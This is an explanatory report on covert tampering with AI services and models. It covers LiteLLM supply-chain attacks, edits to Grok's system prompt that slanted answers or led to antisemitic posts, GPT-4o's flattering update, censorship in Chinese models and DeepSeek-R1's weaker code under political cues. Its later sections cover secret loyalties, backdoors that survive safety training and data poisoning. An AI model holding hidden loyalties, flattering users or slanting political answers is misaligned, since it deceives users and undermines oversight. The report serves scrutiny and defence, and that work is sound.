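Callum McMahon of FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research tools, discovered the attack, according to InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM* (2026). A plugin for his code editor had fetched LiteLLM automatically. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)*, a bug in the malware made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed. Without that bug, the theft might have gone on much longer.

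The size of the exposure is disputed. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, after which, by its timeline, PyPI blocked the files. PyPI reports over 119,000 downloads in 2 hours and 32 minutes. The download rates are similar, at roughly 1,000 and 800 a minute, so the sources mostly disagree about when the block took effect. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, which supports the shorter window, but PyPI hosted the files, so its figure is probably more reliable. Automated systems often download the same package many times, so neither total shows how many victims there were.

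Fast distribution mattered more in this attack than the attackers' patience. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM would have accepted the malicious versions. PyPI now recommends waiting, for example for three days, before installing a new release, so that others can find any malware first. Waiting helps only if some people install sooner, and it delays urgent security fixes unless the customer makes an exception for them.

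LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March, but an attacker got through the new one in October. In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (2026), Jensen and Wang, who work at LiteLLM, trace the breach to a key the company had accidentally published in May. Staff soon noticed and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October the attacker used it to reach an account with control over all of the company's code. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a device in the office, but that week the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve one. The attacker had stolen two engineers' credentials.

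The malicious version appeared on 21 October at about 11:40 UTC. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported it at 12:06, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). By then the attacker had deleted the records of the release runs. PyPI blocked the package at 13:23, and LiteLLM removed the last copies from another distribution service an hour later.

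Attackers have also compromised other packages used to build on AI models. LiteLLM told its customers that a May 2026 attack on more than 170 packages also hit the one that Mistral, a French AI vendor, offers for calling its models. *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that attackers published two malicious versions of the framework in about half an hour in November. All of these attackers wanted credentials, and none of the reports describes a change to what a model told its users. But whoever controls a package like LiteLLM controls the text passing between the user and the model, so the same access would have let an attacker try to influence voters' opinions on a bridge.

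### Signatures and published source code

Software companies sign their updates with a secret key, and the customer's computer checks the signature before installing the update. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key released this exact file, but not that the file is harmless or that the key holder is honest.

The tampered Orion updates carried SolarWinds' own signature because the attackers made their change before the company signed. The XZ Utils attacker had become a legitimate signer, and Liguori (2024) warned on the mailing list against trusting even the project's older files, since the culprit "has access to the signing key". LiteLLM began signing its container images after the March attack, but in October, by its own account, its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. PyPI had recommended a form of signing that shows users when a release has bypassed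 the usual process. That would have exposed the March versions, which the attackers uploaded directly, but not the October one, which went through the usual process. Model signing also cannot expose tampering that goes through the usual process.

Customers also cannot rely on reading published source code, because the supplier may ship something else. Freund found that one part of the XZ backdoor was "solely in the distributed tarballs", the packaged files that Linux distributors download, and missing from the public code. LiteLLM's public code was also clean in March, and the malicious versions had no matching release there. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* treats this mismatch as the main lesson of the incident. The SolarWinds attackers altered Orion while the company's system was compiling it, so engineers could have read the stored code without finding anything.

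Comparing released software with its public source code is often practical. After the March attack, LiteLLM checked 20 earlier PyPI releases against the corresponding public code and found that all matched. This comparison is easy for Python packages, which are mostly readable text, but harder for programs that suppliers ship in compiled form, as instructions for a processor.

### Reproducible builds

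A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Several independent parties can then compile the program and compare hashes of the results. If one differs, they need to find out why. An attacker who controls one build machine, as at SolarWinds, would have to control all the others to avoid a mismatch.

Ordinary builds of the same source code differ for trivial reasons. A compiler may insert the current time or a folder name, or process files in a different order. Debian's volunteers have worked on removing such differences since 2013, and well over 90% of its packages now build identically in their tests. The public cannot rebuild SolarWinds' Orion because its source code is secret, but after the attack SolarWinds began compiling the program in separate environments and comparing the outputs.

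The method shows only that a file matches its source. The XZ distributors would have needed to rebuild the program from the public code, because rebuilding it from the packaged files would have given them all the same backdoor. The method would also have missed Juniper's altered constant, which was in the source itself. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in 1984 that a tampered compiler could insert a backdoor into programs whose source was clean. Builders who all used that compiler would get matching files that all contained the backdoor.

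An AI model's training program, data and settings correspond to source code, and its weights correspond to the finished file. To repeat the process for a leading model, an outsider would need the vendor's data, which is usually secret, and enough computing power to train the model again. Few organisations could afford this for one model, let alone for every update.

Even with all of this, an honest repeat of the training would probably give different weights. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which numbers are added can matter. If a machine keeps three digits and adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Training divides large sums among thousands of processors, whose results may be added in a different order each time. Each difference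 is tiny, but every training step builds on the last, so the differences grow. Replacing a failed processor or using another type of chip adds more.

Repeating a training run normally produces a different model, so a mismatch is not the warning sign it would be between two builds of the same program. Engineers can make runs match on identical hardware by forcing a fixed order of operations, though this usually slows training. In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh got exact repeats on different types of processor by recording how the original run had rounded its numbers. They tested the method on models far smaller than today's leading ones. An auditor could also repeat only a stretch of training between two saved versions of the model, which would take much less computation than a full run.

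Even if retraining reproduced the model exactly, the model could still have been tampered with. If somebody had slipped articles favouring the bridge into the training data, everyone who trained on that data would reproduce the slant, just as builders would have reproduced the XZ backdoor. An exact match can show that the vendor used the training recipe it declared, but someone still has to examine the recipe. The rest of the service is easier to check, because routers, filters and packages such as LiteLLM are largely ordinary software that their suppliers could make reproducible now.

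### Accidental clues and missing cases

Several of these discoveries began with a side effect that had little to do with the attacker's aim. Freund saw slow logins, McMahon's computer crashed, and FireEye found a phone that nobody recognised. Each time, someone decided to investigate a small oddity and was able to do so. Freund could take the program apart and FutureSearch could open the package, but a person who notices something odd about a hosted chatbot can only ask it more questions.

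A change meant to persuade might leave clues too. One line that Anthropic added to Claude Code's prompt in April 2026 lowered performance on a test of something the line wasn't meant to affect. But someone who wants to sway opinion before a referendum doesn't need to contact an unfamiliar server or collect passwords, the signs that security tools look for. The fast discoveries at LiteLLM are therefore weak evidence that anyone would catch a slanted model quickly.

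These cases also cannot show what share of compromises is detected, because the record contains only those that somebody discovered or disclosed. If the public knows of ten, the record would be the same whether attackers had carried out 12 or 1,000, although defenders and leaks would have exposed most of them in the first case and 1% in the second.

The times in the table are probably too short for the same reason. For example, the table can't include a compromise that began in 2020 but won't be discovered until 2035. Clumsy attacks are also likely to be overrepresented, because without its bug, the LiteLLM malware might never have crashed anyone's machine. Looking for side effects is good advice, but it is based on attacks that had them.

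ANOM and Crypto AG are partial exceptions, since the public learned the full story from the operators' announcement and records. Both operations ran for years despite justified suspicions among a few customers or outsiders. This is some evidence that customers are bad at uncovering tampering when the supplier takes part in it. But the sample is only two cases, and it is biased because the FBI had to reveal ANOM to prosecute its users, and the CIA and the BND wrote histories of Crypto AG because they were proud of the work. Estimating a detection rate would require experiments in which one team plants changes and another tries to find them without knowing where they are.

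## Changes to a chatbot's standing instructions

The clearest public examples of changes to what a chatbot tells its users came from inside a vendor, unlike the LiteLLM attacks. Grok's political answers shifted several times during 2025, usually after someone at xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot, edited its system prompt. Grok answers questions in its own app and on X, Musk's social network, where anyone can tag it in a post and get a public reply.

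An operator who edits the system prompt changes every user's next conversation without changing the model's weights. Unlike retraining, this takes only a few lines of text and permission to change a file. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, said that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" how a chatbot responds (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025).

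When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, its answer was "misinformation and disinformation". Musk publicly promised to "fix that by morning", and the new answer was low fertility rates, one of his own causes (WUSF, 2025).

### February 2025: sources about Musk and Trump

xAI released its Grok 3 model in mid-February 2025. Within a week, X users who asked it to show its reasoning about who spread the most misinformation found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI did not hide Grok's prompt at the time, so users could confirm that the line was there.

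Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had added the line to Grok's standing instructions without asking anyone (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk was not involved, and that the company removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. Grok 3 had been out for less than a week, so the line cannot have affected it for longer than that.

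Users saw the instruction and xAI confirmed it, so its existence is established. Everything else, including Musk's innocence, is only xAI's account. The instruction protected the company's owner and a political ally, but that does not show who wanted it, because an employee eager to please could have added it unasked.

Removing the line may not have restored the old answers. When Nolan asked the same questions, Grok replied that Musk amplifies disinformation but is not the worst offender. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in tests from April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The article suggests that xAI may have used other controls, such as further training. An ordinary model update or different search results could also explain the shift. Babuschkin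 answered "Good point" when someone called for openness about controls beyond the prompt as well.

### May 2025: South Africa

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies on X. Users who asked about the renaming of HBO's streaming service, a baseball player's pay or a wrestling match then got replies about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. Aric Toler, a reporter at The New York Times, documented the pattern the same day, and CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed it.

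xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, blamed an "unauthorized modification" that told the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made it had got around the company's review process. xAI did not name the person or say what had happened to them. It had restored the previous prompt by 16 May, so the change lasted two days at most. X seems to have deleted many of the replies, which left reporters' and users' screenshots as the main public evidence.

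Asking Grok about its instructions did not help, because its answers conflicted. It told some users that it had been instructed to treat the genocide as real, but when CNBC asked whether it was programmed to promote the claim, it answered that it was not. A model's description of its own instructions can be a useful lead, as it was in February, but it needs to be checked.

Musk had repeatedly promoted the same claim about South Africa, so many people suspected that he or someone acting for him was behind the edit. The suspicion is reasonable, but it is inferred from who would have liked the result. The public evidence is about equally consistent with a senior person who could ignore the rules and a junior one who evaded them. The crude result suggests that nobody tested the new prompt on ordinary questions first.

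The next day Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested this could be a side effect of an instruction to distrust mainstream accounts, but xAI did not say whether the two were connected. By 21 May Grok was again using mainstream academic sources on both subjects.

### July 2025: a public revision, a hidden one and searches for Musk's views

In June 2025 Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it told a user that right-wing political violence tends to be deadlier. On 4 July he said Grok had improved significantly. Over the following days xAI added instructions to the prompt it now published, telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

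Users soon noticed that Grok's answers had become more conservative. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* that one reply called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes. Musk's public complaints make it likely that he wanted such a change, but they do not show that he wrote or approved the wording.

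The antisemitic posts followed almost at once. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler in public replies on X, singled out people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". These posts were easy to notice. xAI later apologised and traced the behaviour to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which had brought old instructions back into use, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI blamed this "deprecated code" and did not blame any particular person. It said the episode lasted 16 hours, which would mean it ended at about 3 p.m. Pacific time on 8 July. That fits Czopek's record, in which Grok starts to disown the posts at around that time.

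To find the cause, xAI's engineers removed instructions and watched how the output changed. They singled out lines that told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering, to reply like a human, and to be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the last of these does not appear anywhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. Before xAI's explanation, he had guessed from the published prompt that the new lines about biased media and politically incorrect claims were at fault, which was a mistake if xAI is right.

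The prompt may not fully explain the behaviour either. In Willison's *13 posts tagged “xai”*, the programmer Ian Bicking argues that a small change to a system prompt could not make other companies' models behave this way. Musk partly agreed. According to Maginative (2025), he wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that "too much garbage" was coming in from the underlying model. The instructions probably triggered behaviour that xAI's training had left easy to elicit.

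xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, and users found another oddity. Asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, the model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before replying. Willison and others reproduced this, and they could see the search because Grok displayed a log of its reasoning. In tests by the news agency AFP, carried by SpaceDaily, Grok consulted Musk's views on some questions but not on most.

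Grok 4's published prompt did not tell it to look up Musk's views. xAI said the model reasoned that it was an AI made by xAI and had no opinions of its own, so it looked up what the company or Musk thought. Willison had already offered much the same explanation. Asking "who should one" support, instead of "who do you" support, produced a longer answer with a range of sources. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) dates the company's prompt fixes to 13 and 15 July, so the behaviour was public for less than a week. xAI also promised a fix to the model itself.

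### The New York Times analysis

The New York Times tested whether the prompt changes had changed Grok's political answers. Its reporters used xAI's programming interface to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. They repeated the questions under system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, which recreated older versions of the chatbot. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* gives results for prompts from 16 May to 15 July 2025.

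Under the May prompt, Grok declined to say without neutral statistics whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the 6 July prompt, it answered that data suggested the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". When asked how many genders there are, it answered "potentially infinite" on 8 July, but under the 11 July prompt it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two. The 11 July prompt included an instruction not to blindly trust secondary sources such as the mainstream media. On 15 July, xAI restored an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers.

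By 11 July the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. They had moved to the left on about a third, mostly social questions such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted by FlowingData. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* also describes a shift to the left on social issues, whereas The Decoder writes that Grok "still" leans left on them. FlowingData's version is probably better because it quotes the newspaper directly.

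These shares of the 41 questions amount to at least 21 shifts to the right and about 14 to the left. The count alone is weak evidence of a push in one direction, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 31% of the time if 35 answers had moved at random. The pattern by subject is more convincing, as are the answers that changed in the way Musk had asked for. The leftward shifts suggest that a general instruction to be sceptical of the media steers answers imprecisely, and the newspaper took them as a sign that Musk's control was limited.

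The reporters also tested a version for businesses, "Unprompted Grok", which runs without these editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. This is good evidence that the slant in the public version came more from the instructions than from the weights.

However, tests through the programming interface leave out parts of the service on X, such as the posts that Grok reads before replying. They also work only for prompts that somebody has saved. The earliest prompt in the reported results dates from just after xAI promised to publish its prompts, so the newspaper probably relied on the published record.

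### What became of xAI's remedies

xAI made three promises after the South Africa incident. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share files and keep a history of changes. It would add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review, and it would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Because the prompts were published, reporters could read the new lines about biased media within days and connect them to the answers users were getting. But within two months of the promise, Grok was running instructions that were not in the published record. Willison noted that xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, and urged it to make each new prompt appear there automatically. This would keep xAI from forgetting to publish a prompt, but not from deliberately running a different one. Outsiders can compare published versions,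 but proving that the service is using them would take attestation.

The stricter review is harder to judge from outside. xAI says the July failure began with a change to software that decided which instructions to load, so a review that covered only edits to the prompt text might have missed it. The monitoring did not work well enough. xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately, but the bot kept posting until the afternoon.

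As of November 2025, xAI was still publishing its system prompts. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, listed published prompts for Grok 4, Grok 3, the bot on X and other Grok products. Of the eight companies it examined, only xAI and Anthropic published system prompts for their leading models. Anthropic has done so since August 2024 and promised to log changes, but it publishes only the prompts for its apps and leaves out the descriptions of tools the model can use. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese companies published none.

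Since then xAI seems to have stopped updating its published Grok prompts. In September 2026, the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, as the company now calls itself there, showed that the prompts had last changed on 18 November 2025, although other projects on the page had changed in September. The company released several new models in between, so the prompt probably changed during those ten months. xAI did publish the system prompt of its programming tool, Grok Build, in July 2026, when it released the tool's code after users discovered that the tool was uploading their files. Willison noted that the code arrived as a single release with no history, so nobody could compare versions.

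The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, credits Anthropic with continuing to publish its prompts and gives xAI a failing grade overall.

An election study from October 2026 shows what outsiders can learn without a published prompt. Convovo, a research group, worked with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University and asked two models whom to vote for in 479 US races. They used the companies' programming interfaces with web search on and asked each question three times. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of the answers that named a major-party candidate, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%. These figures exclude 375 refusals by Grok and 313 by GPT. The companies' consumer apps declined to answer the same question.

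The researchers also found that a request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) that users could neither see nor remove. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) calls them possible hidden instructions. They could also be harmless, such as a description of the search tool. In 2025, xAI's published collection of prompts included one that it placed before requests from outside developers. That collection is now out of date, and the content of the extra text cannot be determined from the token count alone.

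The lopsided result also does not prove that anyone intended it. In a test of 30 races without web search, Grok refused to choose in 27, while GPT still picked the Democrat in 24. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference came mostly from its weights, and that Grok's depended on what it searched for and which sources it used. Either a hidden instruction or training could steer those searches.

### OpenAI's flattering update

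The update that accidentally made GPT-4o flattering in April 2025 changed the model's weights, not its prompt. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update had passed the company's checks before release. It did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the test and trial results over their impressions and later said this was the wrong call.

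None of the release tests measured flattery, even though OpenAI's published Model Spec listed it as a behaviour to avoid. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, found it concerning that the company had released a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones it wanted.

A deliberate slant could also pass the same checks if nobody had written a test for it. User ratings could even favour it, because people often like answers that agree with them, and a model made to persuade could start by agreeing. OpenAI has since promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release, to test for flattery, and to announce even subtle updates. With announcements, outsiders know when to compare old and new answers.

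A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's hidden prompt before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain the flattery. OpenAI said the main cause was in training, so the comparison may mostly have revealed the corrective prompt that OpenAI had added as a stopgap. Even a complete and genuine history of prompts would not show a change in the model's weights.

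### How visible the changes were

Only some of these episodes fit the definition of covert tampering. The February instruction does, because someone added it deliberately and without announcing it, and it protected Musk and Trump. If Babuschkin's account is true, the tamperer was an insider. The May edit was also deliberate and unannounced, but nobody has established whose interests it was meant to serve. The early July revision was published, so it was not covert. The instructions behind the antisemitic posts were missing from the public record, but xAI says their return was accidental. The searches for Musk's views followed no known instruction.

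The February and May edits are good evidence of weak control over access. By xAI's account, one employee could change the instructions for a service with millions of users without asking anyone, and three months later somebody evaded the review process. Requiring a second person's approval would probably have stopped the first edit if the software had enforced it.

The Grok incidents are poor evidence about how well a careful person could hide a change. People noticed the May edit, which concerned South Africa, because it affected answers to questions about baseball and Grok's replies on X are public. In February, Grok showed users its instructions. In *Make The Prompt Public*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls the May episode comical and the February one potentially more sinister, and it worries most about subtler edits in the future. That concern seems right. An instruction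 to ignore sources critical of a new bridge would not affect answers about baseball, and voters who asked about the bridge would get fluent replies that cited real documents. If the operator also hid the prompt and the model's reasoning, voters would see only the answers.

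## Changes made in training

In February 2025, X users could quote the instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump. If someone at xAI had trained the same preference into the model, there would have been no instruction to quote, because training makes many small adjustments to billions of weights, based on examples or ratings of the model's answers. A customer who has only the weights would have to infer the preference from the model's behaviour.

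A trained preference is also copied with the model's weights, whereas a system prompt stays with the operator. In November 2026, after seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Each derivative retains the original's training with no disclosure of its origin, and replacing one can take months.

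### What Chinese law requires of a model

The best-documented state influence on trained models comes from public law. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, issued in 2023, require models offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and pass a state security review, according to IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026). Taiwan News, reporting on an April 2025 study by the House Select Committee, adds that AI-generated content must support the "correct political direction". Because the rules are public, a slant that follows from them is not covert tampering. But someone using a renamed copy of a Chinese model may not know that the rules applied to it.

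The 2025 House study described two layers of censorship at DeepSeek. A filter deletes some responses before users see them, and the model itself has a built-in bias. The downloadable weights contain the bias but not the filter, and IANS reports that the censorship persists when people run DeepSeek's models privately.

The US government has measured this bias through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST. In 2025 NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. CAISI's newest results on such narratives, published in December 2025, are for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the party talking points tested in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic, so an evaluator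 who asked only in English would have missed most of the slant. In Chinese, Kimi scored about the same as a version of DeepSeek-R1 that was the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

CAISI's 2026 reports on Chinese models cover subjects other than political slant. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for capability and cost, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capability, security and safeguards against misuse. In September CAISI assessed the cyber capabilities of the next model, GLM-5.3 (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The government's published figures on political slant are therefore a year old, and Chinese vendors have released several new models since.

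For *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to newer Chinese, American and other models on behalf of Vals AI, a private company that tests models. Some Chinese models criticised their government. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely did, and often endorsed the official position instead. Because an endorsement reads like any other answer, it doesn't alert users that the subject is sensitive, as a refusal would.

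The German AI company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics and got balanced answers only 17 to 41% of the time, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). Otherwise, the models repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused to answer. This is compatible with Ozerov's result, since a model can criticise the government on some questions and still fail to give a balanced answer on most.

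Some of this slant may be unintentional. Most of the models that Ozerov tested, including American ones, were more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. Ozerov cites a 2026 study by Waight and colleagues, which found that models tend to be more favourable to a country with little press freedom in that country's language than in others. This is probably because much of the text available in that language has passed the censors. However, the gap between languages was much larger in Chinese models, which suggests that their developers' choices add to it.

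Ozerov also found that Chinese models generally leaned less towards China when the system prompt said they were working for a company in the United States. So models already adjust their political answers to clues about where they are and who is asking. A chatbot meant to persuade undecided voters would need the same ability. Because of this, two groups can also get different answers about a bridge even if no one has tampered with the model.

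Some developers have reduced the slant in Alibaba's Qwen models by retraining them, but Ozerov found that it could still appear afterwards. A business that adapts someone else's model should therefore test the result for the original vendor's biases as well as its own.

### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. China's published rules do not require flawed code.

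CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks from ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. It combined each task with 121 versions of the system prompt, which added details irrelevant to the task. One version might say that the code was for a healthcare provider, and another that it was for an organisation run by Uyghurs. CrowdStrike ran every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 tests per model. It used the raw weights without DeepSeek's filters, so the results came from the model itself.

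19% of R1's programs were vulnerable when nothing was added to the prompt. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) reports a rate of 16% for one of the Western models in the comparison. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though the published figures give 43%.

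That result is weaker than it looks from the total of 30,250 tests, because each version of the prompt was tested only 250 times. A rate of 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with 47 or 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also comes from 250 independent runs, a gap at least this wide in either direction would occur by chance about 3% of the time. With 120 versions to compare against the baseline, three or four such gaps should appear even if the wording had no effect.

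CrowdStrike also says that mentions of Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China), the Uyghurs or Tibet made the code significantly less secure. A consistent pattern across those subjects would be much better evidence than the single Tibetan case, but the company did not publish the rates. Uren suspected CrowdStrike of picking its most egregious results, and noted that readers cannot tell how R1 performed on prompts about Taiwan, Hong Kong or other Tibetan customers.

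The scoring adds some uncertainty because another language model judged every program. It identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of a sample of 85 programs that a person had also scored. Random mistakes by the judge would tend to hide a real difference, but if a mention of Tibet made the judge stricter, its mistakes could create a false one.

DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. It often wrote out a detailed plan in its visible reasoning, then ended with a one-line refusal. No filter was running, so the cause must be in the model's weights.

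DeepSeek made the smaller versions of R1 by training existing models on R1's responses. CrowdStrike tested one built on Llama, a model from the American company Meta, and found largely the same pattern, often in a more extreme form. So the behaviour apparently spread through R1's responses, without anyone copying R1's weights. A customer who asks only which company built the original model could miss this.

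CrowdStrike sells security products and benefits when customers worry about AI-written code, which is a reason to seek independent replication. R1's weights are public, so other researchers can attempt it.

### Design or side effect

DeepSeek, or the Chinese state through DeepSeek, could have trained R1 to write worse code for disfavoured groups. CrowdStrike thinks this is unlikely. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this association then affected unrelated work. Other researchers have seen a similar effect, which they call emergent misalignment, where a model trained to behave badly in one narrow task starts to behave badly in others. Given the refusals, it is also possible that training R1 to turn some customers away made it less careful when it did help them.

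The Tibetan example is evidence against sabotage. China governs Tibet, so an industrial control system there would most likely belong to a Chinese company or the state, and a Chinese saboteur would have little reason to weaken it. A saboteur would also want to know where the flaws were, and nothing in the study suggests that R1 put them in predictable places.

However, a careful saboteur would aim for a small rise in ordinary-looking mistakes. Crypto AG's owners insisted that any weakness a customer found must look like an error. If deliberate and careless training would both produce 68 vulnerable programs out of 250, counting vulnerable programs cannot distinguish them, however many tests someone runs. More tests can establish that the effect is real and which words trigger it.

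Evidence about intent must come from other sources, such as training data that pairs flawed code with the names of particular groups, or a message asking for it. CrowdStrike notes that Chinese law requires AI providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. The Chinese government may therefore be able to find out why R1 behaves this way, but DeepSeek's foreign customers cannot.

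Despite this uncertainty, Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who had sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from US government devices, told Politico that the research showed the party "will use any tool at its disposal to undermine our national security". Uren thought this conclusion was not entirely justified on technical grounds. A government can reasonably refuse to use a model whose code gets worse for unexplained reasons, but it needs more evidence to claim sabotage.

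### Secret loyalties and ordinary backdoors

If DeepSeek had intended the effect in order to serve the Chinese state, R1 would have had a secret loyalty, meaning an undisclosed disposition, deliberately put into a model, to advance a principal's interests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* contrasts this with an overt loyalty, which critics and competitors can respond to, such as one that a vendor writes into its published rules.

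*Secretly loyal AIs*, a post from October 2025, reserves the term "secretly loyal" for sophisticated behaviour, such as scheming for the principal or reacting to subtle signs of where the model is running. It excludes models that go wrong by accident and models that merely drop their safety rules when someone types a password. The password is a backdoor, but it serves whoever knows it rather than a particular principal. This account follows a broader use of the term, which also covers simple behaviour as long as it serves a particular principal.

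Secret loyalties differ in how broadly they activate and how freely the model chooses what to do. An ordinary backdoor is narrow in both respects because a specific signal triggers a specific response. The table illustrates these differences with a chatbot that secretly serves the bridge's builders.

| | The model takes a fixed action | The model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| **A specific signal activates it** | A certain phrase makes it recommend a yes vote | A certain phrase makes it argue for the bridge in whatever way seems likely to work |
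| **The model judges when to act** | It repeats one favourable claim whenever the user seems undecided | It looks for chances to help the builders in any conversation, including ones about tax or traffic |

An investigator who finds the signal in the top-left case can trigger the behaviour at will and show it to others. In the bottom-right case, no signal triggers the behaviour, and the model's answers can all differ. But the model would have to show the behaviour far more often, which gives outsiders more chances to notice a pattern.

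Banerjee and Aarne sort attacks on a model's behaviour into political bias, basic backdoors and sophisticated secret loyalties. A slant aimed at undecided voters doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. It serves a principal and requires the model to judge who is asking, but not to plan. Ozerov's results suggest that current models can do most of this.

### What experiments have shown

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained test models to behave badly only when the prompt gave a certain year. They then applied the usual kinds of safety training that vendors use to correct a model's behaviour before release. The hidden behaviour survived and was most persistent in the largest models, and one kind of safety training taught models to hide it better. So if a vendor receives a tampered model, or an insider alters the vendor's own model, the vendor cannot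 assume that later training will remove the hidden behaviour.

An attacker can also create a simple backdoor by planting a small number of documents in a model's training data. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this on models of several sizes and found that the number needed stayed roughly constant, even though the larger models learned from far more clean text. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would have made large models much harder to corrupt.

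Both results have limits. The second study tested a trivial behaviour in models much smaller than the leading ones, and it left open whether more complex behaviour would be as easy to plant. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* argues that a broad loyalty is probably harder to plant. A model already has a lot of information about what a government or company wants, so training doesn't need to supply it. But training the model to pursue those aims reliably as its own goal may take much more data than teaching it one fixed response.

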